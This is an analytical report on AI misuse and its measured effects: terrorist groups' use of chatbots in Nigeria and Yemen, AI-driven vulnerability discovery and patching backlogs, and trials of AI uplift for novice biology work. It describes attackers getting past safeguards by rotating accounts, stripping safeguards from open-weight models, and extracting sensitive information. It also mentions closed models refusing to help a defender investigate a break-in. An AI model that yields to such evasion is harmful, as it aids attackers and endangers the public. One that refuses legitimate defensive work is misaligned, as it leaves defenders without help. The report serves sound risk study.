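The most detailed evidence about a terrorist organization comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, some of them several times. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions had set up units to put questions to AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and brought laptops. The units had accounts with several companies, so when a chatbot refused or a company closed an account, they could try another. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

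Former members said AI had helped them identify captured weapons, make bombs more powerful and learn from failed attacks. One fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60 of them, then learning from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. But when fighters in one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so they could cross trenches, 18 died in training while eight made the jump, according to The Decoder.

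Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, but what they described is consistent with an organization that had fighters, weapons and money but too few specialists. Juelich also found that safeguards that might stop one impatient person did not reliably stop trained users who had spare accounts and someone to ask for help.

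A weapons cell in northern Yemen that lacked software engineers used Claude Code to write guidance software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the cell's attempts to build guided weapons, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometers. Anthropic did not name the group, but the location and the weapons suggest the Houthis, who control the area. According to Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report*, safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but the cell got around some of the safeguards.

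The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the users were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. But a ban only stops a group from getting more help and doesn't take away what it has already made. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* reports that by the time Anthropic banned the users' accounts, they had built simulation software that works offline without Claude.

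### What Aum Shinrikyo had and lacked

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than most would-be mass killers. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and trained scientists. It tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, and caused no known deaths. It did make sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more sought treatment after the subway attack. But the factory it built to make sarin in enormous quantities never worked properly, and the cult prepared the batch for the subway in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

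*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a similar group with AI could cause far more harm, because AI could guide it through each stage. This is plausible where the obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Some of the cult's scientists worked outside the fields they had trained in, and they could hardly ask an outside expert why something had failed, but a capable model might have told them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a similar warning from the think tank CNAS, that AI could help nonstate groups troubleshoot failed experiments and so acquire biological agents faster.

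Even with better advice, the cult would still have had to build the factory and run it without poisoning the staff. It also murdered members who tried to leave, which probably discouraged others from reporting bad news to its leader, Shoko Asahara. Better advice does little for an organization whose leader doesn't want to hear it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* makes a similar distinction between planning and coordination. It forecasts that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise the success rate of catastrophic terrorism, but sees only a realistic possibility, with low confidence, that AI will help terrorists coordinate.

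AI might also have made Aum harder to detect, because a group that needs fewer specialists has fewer people who might talk. On the other hand, the developer of a closed model might have noticed the cult's questions. Secrecy was a smaller problem for Aum than one might expect, however, as the police did not raid its main compound until two days after the subway attack.

The cult already had the money, premises and equipment that AI can't supply. Very few groups with such intentions have all three, and expert advice would probably make the most difference to those few.

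### Do motive and competence still rarely meet?

Amodei argues that people able to cause a catastrophe seldom want to, and a similar argument applies to computer crime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's findings, notes that a complete intrusion used to require more skill than most attackers had, and that this barrier is weakening. The extortion and ransomware cases are consistent with that.

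Physical attacks usually require more than skill. Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out an attack that requires knowledge, materials, trusted helpers and months of patience, and each requirement independently rules out 90% of them. On average, one person would meet all four. If AI gave everyone the knowledge, ten would. For a computer crime that requires only knowledge, the number would rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Both numbers rise tenfold, but the physical attack remains rare.

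Even tenfold is probably too high for the physical attack, because the requirements aren't independent. Someone patient enough to spend months on a plot and able to recruit helpers is also more likely than average to have learned the necessary science already, so AI would add less for that person. The people who gain the most knowledge from AI would often fail for other reasons. But AI may also make up for some lack of patience by breaking a project into small steps and tracking them, and it can do work that would otherwise need a helper.

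History suggests that more than a lack of knowledge held terrorists back. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, many terrorists are well educated, yet in the two decades after the September 11 attacks they managed only crude weapons of mass destruction that killed few people. The article nevertheless expects AI and synthetic biology to put pathogens within their reach. A more skeptical article, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, says that many of the threats expected from AI are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have always preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

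That preference gives terrorists reason to avoid exotic weapons, but little reason to avoid AI. Free chatbots are accessible and easy to adapt, and Boko Haram began using them within a few years. AI's unreliability is a stronger reason to avoid it, as the motorcycle training showed, but models are improving. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary, and the Nigerian interviews mostly describe gains of that kind.

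Small gains so far don't rule out a sudden large one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. We now have enough experience with computer crime to say that access to AI makes up for a good deal of missing skill. We have hardly any with mass-casualty attacks, so forecasts have to rest on which obstacles AI can remove. Trials with volunteers are a safer way to test this than waiting for attacks to happen.

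### What the records miss

Almost everything known about misuse comes from companies watching their own services. RUSI notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. This may be partly because criminals prefer closed models, which are better and need no special hardware. But misuse of a downloaded model is also much less likely to be recorded, since no developer can see it.

A made-up example shows how much uneven detection could distort the record. If 1,000 people misuse closed models and developers catch 30% of them, the record contains 300 cases. If another 500 people misuse downloaded models and the police catch 1% of them, that adds five more. Closed models would then account for 98% of the recorded cases but only two-thirds of the people misusing AI.

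Companies also choose which cases to publish. According to Zee News, Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 report were among the most notable and sophisticated it had found, not typical ones. Such a report is good evidence of what some attackers can do with AI, but poor evidence of what most of them do. It also omits attackers the company never noticed.

Tech Against Terrorism found nearly 30,000 free copies of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. It traced one to a self-described National Socialist who ran it as a paid chatbot service. People now remove the safeguards from the latest models within three days of release, compared with more than three weeks in 2024. Access has become easy, but many people download such models for research or out of curiosity, so the number of copies is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

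*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds that open-source AI poses a growing risk as it spreads to malicious non-state actors, and that policy has not kept pace. The paper follows a project that UNIDIR announced in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) to map how such groups could get AI and whether existing arms-control arrangements could stop them. Those arrangements mostly control materials and equipment that a government can count and inspect, rather than files that can be copied. The armed groups in Nigeria and Yemen relied mainly on commercial services, so UNIDIR's concern is partly about what such groups will do once companies get better at shutting them out.

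Better evidence would have to come from outside the companies. Police can examine the computers they seize, and researchers can interview people who have left armed groups. Both methods are slow. Boko Haram began using AI in 2023, but Juelich's interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, when much better models were available.

### The first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out what led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this method to terrorism. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar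 thresholds.

The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such event might happen. It concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which companies and government institutes also mainly test for. Casper's most specific prediction in the interview is that the attackers will probably use either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

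Casper thinks that a closed model with a full set of safeguards, and with dangerous material left out of its training data, is very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse. But some developers of closed models don't take all these measures, and a user can alter an open-weight model for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. An attacker with a choice will therefore tend to use a less protected model.

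Most recorded misuse so far has involved the leading closed models, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because the records are biased toward closed models and many of the cases predate the latest safeguards. Juelich's study doesn't test whether Boko Haram's methods would still work against those safeguards. The prediction also concerns much larger attacks, which developers watch for most closely. An attacker might still choose a well-protected closed model if it were much more capable than anything else available, so the prediction depends partly on the lag staying short.

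With open models about six months behind, Casper thought that one might match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He considered a major event credible within months or a year or two. He was less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident to study, though he mentioned an attack in India whose planners had consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin.

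It may be hard to tell when the first major event has happened. Boko Haram killed more than 50 people in single attacks long before it had chatbots, so a death toll above the threshold would not show that the attackers needed AI. Investigators would have to find out what the attackers asked the model, what answers they got and whether they could have managed without it. If the attackers ran the model on their own computer and then destroyed the computer, investigators may have nothing to examine.

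## Has AI made computer systems easier or harder to attack?

Computer security offers the best measurements of what happens when attackers and defenders get the same tools. So far, AI has probably made the products of large technology companies harder to attack, because those companies now find and fix flaws many times faster. Organizations that install updates slowly, or can't install them at all, have gained much less and may be worse off. The number of flaws that attackers are known to use has risen, though more slowly than the number of known flaws.

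### Fuzzers and worms

A fuzzer is a program that feeds random or malformed input to other programs to see what makes them crash. Crashes often reveal flaws that an attacker could use. In 1990 the computer scientist Barton Miller and colleagues reported that fuzzing crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the standard programs on the Unix systems they tested. They gave away their tools and results, but when they tested again in 1995, about 40% of the bugs they had reported were still there.

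Fuzzing nevertheless became mainly a defensive tool. Since 2016, Google has run fuzzers on important open-source programs for free. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools because they paid for much of the development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

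A fuzzer finds a crash, but somebody with unusual skill has to turn it into an attack. The best language models can now do much of that work too, so free access to them probably helps unskilled attackers more than free access to fuzzers did.

Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, are a less reassuring precedent. The first major one spread in 1988. By 2000, amateurs could do serious damage online. That year, a 15-year-old knocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline by flooding them with traffic. Attackers had the advantage for years, a period that Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge but call brief. In January 2003, the Slammer worm reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Microsoft didn't switch on the Windows firewall by default until August 2004, almost 16 years after the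 first major worm. Automatic updates, better operating systems and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) also helped make large outbreaks rarer.

In April 2017, a group of hackers published attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier for the most important of the flaws these tools exploited. In May, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England. By then the attack tool and the patch were both freely available, but many hospitals had not installed the patch.

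### What a doubled count of flaws means

Each flaw that enters the main public catalog gets an identification number called a CVE. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. The growth surprised even specialists. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 flaws for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Part of the rise came from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloging and adding old records.

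A newly recorded flaw has usually been in the software for some time, and recording it often means that the developer has fixed it or soon will. The number of recorded flaws is therefore a better measure of how hard people are looking for them than of how dangerous the software is.

Companies do much of the searching for flaws in their own code. Google fixed 433 flaws in a July update to its Chrome browser, up from 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and had found 401 of the 433 itself, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that attackers were already using only one of them. By then Microsoft had fixed over 4,000 flaws in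 2026, while the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited flaws.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws across all software, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws. The table compares the number this implies with the number VulnCheck actually added to its list of exploited flaws. The 2025 figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

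| | All of 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 | 100,222 |
| 1.4% of that number | 674 | 1,403 |
| Flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list | 884 | 1,363 |
| Additions as a share of flaws recorded | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The share fell from 2025, but the number of exploited flaws is already 54% higher, with seven weeks of the year left. If VulnCheck keeps adding flaws at the same average pace, the total will reach about 1,570 by the end of December, 78% more than in 2025.

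The shares in the table are also a little misleading, because many of the flaws that attackers start using in a given year are older. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had used only 1% of 2025's flaws by the end of that year. That is about 480 flaws, so roughly 400 of the 884 that attackers started using in 2025 must have dated from earlier years. The website Zero Day Clock tracks both counts but doesn't calculate the percentage. More organizations may now issue CVE numbers, which would inflate the count of recorded flaws but not the count of exploited ones. The number of exploited flaws is more useful than the percentage for judging danger.

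### Are attackers finding more, or moving faster?

In the first half of 2026, attackers seem to have exploited security flaws somewhat faster, but not many more of them. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But attackers began using only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

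Recorded Future, another security company, told Bloomberg that the average time attackers needed had fallen from 72 hours to 24. Both companies report a large fall, but they must be measuring different things, perhaps timing from different starting points or leaving out flaws that attackers ignore for months.

If AI were giving attackers a large private supply of flaws, more attacks should come before the flaws are published. In 2025, 29% of newly exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication, or about 128 per half-year. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23%, or 116 flaws. Not all of these were zero-days, since developers had sometimes announced a flaw before it got an identifying number. Still, the zero-day formula predicts a rise in zero-days when both sides improve from a low base, and that rise had not appeared by June.

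Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded that AI had had a real but modest effect on exploitation, and that claims of danger went beyond the evidence. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it has little commercial reason to play them down.

If VulnCheck's November total follows the same rules as Garrity's count, the company added 868 exploited flaws in the four and a half months after June, which would raise the monthly rate from about 80 to more than 190. Most of the increase seems to be very recent, because Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's list with several others, had only 674 new entries in the first eight months of the year. The totals alone don't show whether attacks surged in the fall or VulnCheck added a batch of older cases.

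The timing at least makes a surge plausible. From August onward, anyone could download a model with hacking skills close to those of Mythos Preview, so the calm first half of 2026 mostly reflects a time when only selected organizations had such a model.

### Project Glasswing and its backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain essential software, so that they could fix its flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

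Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The repair record looks terrible at first sight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on November 2. Out of 37,966 possible flaws, the ledger listed 7,349 individually, and 5,276 remained after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 and was about to report the other 193. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure".

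The 4% figure is probably too harsh, partly because so many of the reports are new. Suppose the total number of reports doubles every two months and maintainers fix every flaw exactly three months after hearing of it, which is about the 90 days that developers conventionally get before the finder publishes a flaw. At any moment, they will have fixed only 35% of the flaws reported so far, even though they will eventually fix them all. The actual ledger grew about that fast, from roughly 2,300 reported or fixed flaws in early September to 5,100 eight weeks later, although Anthropic updates it in large batches, so some of the newly listed reports may have been older.

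The ledger also seems to miss many repairs. Its accompanying dashboard counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The two counts already differed in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Over the next eight weeks, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Some developers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to find those patches itself.

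Not every reported flaw deserves a fix, and a volunteer who leaves a trivial one until next year may be making a sensible choice. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company's count of confirmed findings includes ones that maintainers have decided not to fix.

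Even so, 12% is far below the 35% in the example. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. The two sets of flaws differ, but if the fixed share were low only because many flaws had been reported recently, it would probably have risen in the six months since. Maintainers appear to be fixing more flaws than before but falling further behind.

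Unrepaired flaws matter more if other people can find them too. The ledger contains a hint that they can. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Some of the duplicates may be flaws Anthropic found twice. But if different searchers are increasingly finding the same flaws, an attacker with a similar model will find many of those still awaiting repair. In that case, the number of flaws awaiting repair matters more than the number still undiscovered.

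### From discovery to installation

A hospital remains vulnerable to a software flaw until it installs the repair. AI has made finding flaws far faster but has barely sped up the installation of repairs.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching code, proving that a flaw can be exploited | Choosing what to search |
| Report | Sorting findings, writing them up | Confirming that the flaw is real and serious |
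| Repair | Drafting a patch | A maintainer who understands the code and accepts the change |
| Release | Running tests | Deciding when to publish |
| Installation | Listing the affected machines | Testing, downtime, replacing old equipment |

The AI model Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a software library that billions of devices use to secure their connections, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. For flaws like this one, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a report. This takes so much labor that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic then introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers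 who asked for every finding.

This moves the work from Anthropic to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor. Curl had already stopped paying for bug reports in January because AI-generated ones were overwhelming the team. Since late October it has asked people to post minor flaws publicly and has handled only serious ones in private.

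In the spring, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code can go much faster because they have paid engineers, control the code and don't have to persuade a stranger that the problem is real. Business customers used a new Anthropic security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. But even Microsoft has had trouble keeping up. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* (2026) cites a ProPublica report that Mythos had found 231 critical or important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April alone, and that engineers were racing to clear the backlog.

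Money can help with repair. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). But the experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) still considered repair the bottleneck in October.

Once a patch is out, every user has to install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Tenable (2026) summarizes Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches, in which the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. The study also found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. Attackers typically take 80 days to exploit a flaw, which is longer than the median time to patch. But nearly a quarter of the flaws they use are already under attack on the day of publication,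 and no patching schedule is fast enough for those.

Larger updates can be harder to install because security teams often test an update first to make sure it won't break other software, and an update with 1,400 fixes changes far more code than one with 100. Organizations can respond by installing the urgent fixes first. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed deadlines and told organizations to start with flaws that attackers are using and machines exposed to the internet, in some cases within three days.

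### Large companies and everyone else

Google can use its own models to search its code for flaws, then write patches and send them to browsers that mostly update themselves. A small hospital, by contrast, may have two technicians, a scanner that runs only on an old version of Windows, and no night when it can safely shut everything down for updates. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are generally optimistic about defense, expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk during the transition.

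Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call such places "trailing-edge organizations". Many have survived with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose breaking into a small water utility takes $20,000 worth of a hacker's time and earns a $50,000 ransom one time in ten. Each attempt brings in $5,000 on average, so the hacker looks elsewhere. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the utility becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed.

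Giving the utility the same model doesn't restore the balance by itself, because someone has to supervise the model, understand its findings and make it work with equipment that must not stop. Ee and Kraprayoon add that security companies have little incentive to build products for such small and varied customers, and that even an employer who raises salaries may wait years for enough trained people.

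Small organizations benefit from their suppliers' work. A school that uses Chrome gets all 433 of Google's July fixes without hiring anyone, and one that keeps its email with a large provider gets that provider's defenses. Organizations are worst off when they depend on a product that its supplier no longer supports. Supermarkets use a device called XWEB EVO to control their refrigerators, and its manufacturer stopped issuing patches in March. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, and 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US database, somebody tried to exploit one on one of VulnCheck's decoys. Better discovery of flaws did little to help these supermarkets, which could only disconnect the device from the internet or replace it. France blames an Iranian military unit for sabotaging the refrigeration of about 700 supermarkets, and investigators found XWEB controllers among the compromised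 equipment, though VulnCheck saw no link between that campaign and the attempts on its decoys.

Defenders can also lose access to AI tools when they need them. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, closed models refused to help, and it had to use an open-weight one. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to prevent such refusals by lifting some safeguards for approved security professionals. It suits companies that have security staff and apply in advance, but a school district is unlikely to have applied before it discovers an intruder.

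### What would show a net shift

How often attackers get in and how much damage they do matter most, but none of the 2026 figures measures either. A list of exploited flaws counts each flaw once, whether attackers used it on one victim or ten thousand. Verizon's 31% is a share of breaches, so it could rise because other kinds of break-in became rarer. The lists also leave out flaws that never get a CVE number, including those in the many small programs that people now have AI write for a single task. Help Net Security warns that these programs often contain flaws. AI products are also becoming targets, and Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems for the first half of 2026.

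The most convincing evidence would be the number of successful break-ins per thousand organizations, and the losses from them, with separate figures for large companies, hospitals, schools and utilities. A combined figure could fall because banks and software companies became much safer, even while break-ins at hospitals rose.

Until such figures exist, a few indirect measures can suggest whether attackers or defenders are winning. If defenders are, attackers should rely more on flaws that already have patches, organizations should install those patches sooner, and the number of newly exploited flaws should level off even as discovery continues. A rise in attacks that exploit flaws before they are published would suggest that attackers are winning. So would a growing number of flaws still unrepaired six months after someone reported them, since open-weight models will usually have caught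 up by then. VulnCheck's figures for the second half of 2026 will be the first to cover several months in which anyone could download a model close to the one that Glasswing's partners had in April.

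## Does wide access to AI make biological attack more likely?

Wide access to AI probably makes a biological attack somewhat more likely, but no public trial has shown that AI gets many more untrained people through the laboratory work. AI greatly improves novices' answers to written biology problems, but in the largest trial in a real laboratory, it made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

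### What an attacker has to get through

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at RAND, says that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. Researchers have studied some of these stages much more than others.

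| Stage | What researchers have tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information and planning | Written answers, plans, tasks on a computer | Large gains for novices |
| Materials | Mainly plans for getting them | Little evidence about actually getting them |
| Laboratory work | One large trial, a few tiny ones | Modest gain or none, with 2025 models |
| Weaponization and release | No public trials | Unknown |

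Guerra says that the risk of the whole sequence is really hard to test, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of single stages.

### Novices at a computer

The largest gains come from studies that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several of the best AI models of mid-2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

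Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts without AI for four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people with more practice could get better results. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

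AI companies run similar tests before they release a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares their results (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts. In 2025, it measured a 2.53-fold improvement in planning with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra safeguards, which it called a precaution.

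Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing plans that novices made using the company's new model, Beam, with plans made using the open-weight Kimi K3. Because the baseline was an AI model, the trial couldn't measure uplift over the internet alone. It was also too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

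### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of AI help with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

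Each participant had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organizers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks, which together modeled the laboratory part of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded.

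The trial had only nine successes, so it can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

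Other measures suggest a modest benefit. When participants had to keep cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it was larger (80% against 63%) and significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

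Their estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32. A true effect of that size would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to 8.7%, and by the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. The smaller laboratory studies therefore add very little evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an Anthropic study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten people in which the AI group did slightly better.

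The result surprised most specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the sample included only 17 virologists.

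Participants in the laboratory trial also had to find and understand the information they needed, so the result already includes any help AI gave them with this. Multiplying the laboratory gain by the fourfold gain on written problems to get a total would therefore be wrong.

### Why high scores may not carry over to the bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. But experts wrote those questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to order the right materials.

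Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think that the models helped them less, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped.

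Long procedures also magnify small errors. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the whole procedure only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Real participants could try again, so the example exaggerates the difficulty. But it suggests that a fairly small improvement in the models could greatly increase the number of people who finish.

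The trial may have underestimated what AI can do for a determined person. One of its senior authors, writing for METR, points out that many people are slow to learn to use these models well, and that others can take months to build helpful tools on top of them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

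In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organizers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project on their own.

Machines may eventually replace some of the manual skill that laboratory work requires. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents beat the median expert on all three computer-based tasks tested, and a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions a model had written. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can begin to operate specialized biological software, which could let people without the training use it. Using a robot doesn't require a steady hand, but someone still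 has to own, supply and repair it.

Written tests have become less useful for tracking models' progress in biology. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tests' tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which the researchers think are relevant to real risks.

### People who already have a laboratory

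Trained biologists already have some of the skills that the novices lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern, but they could check for it in only one task, and all their participants were close to beginners. METR's author says that trials with expert teams will be substantially harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

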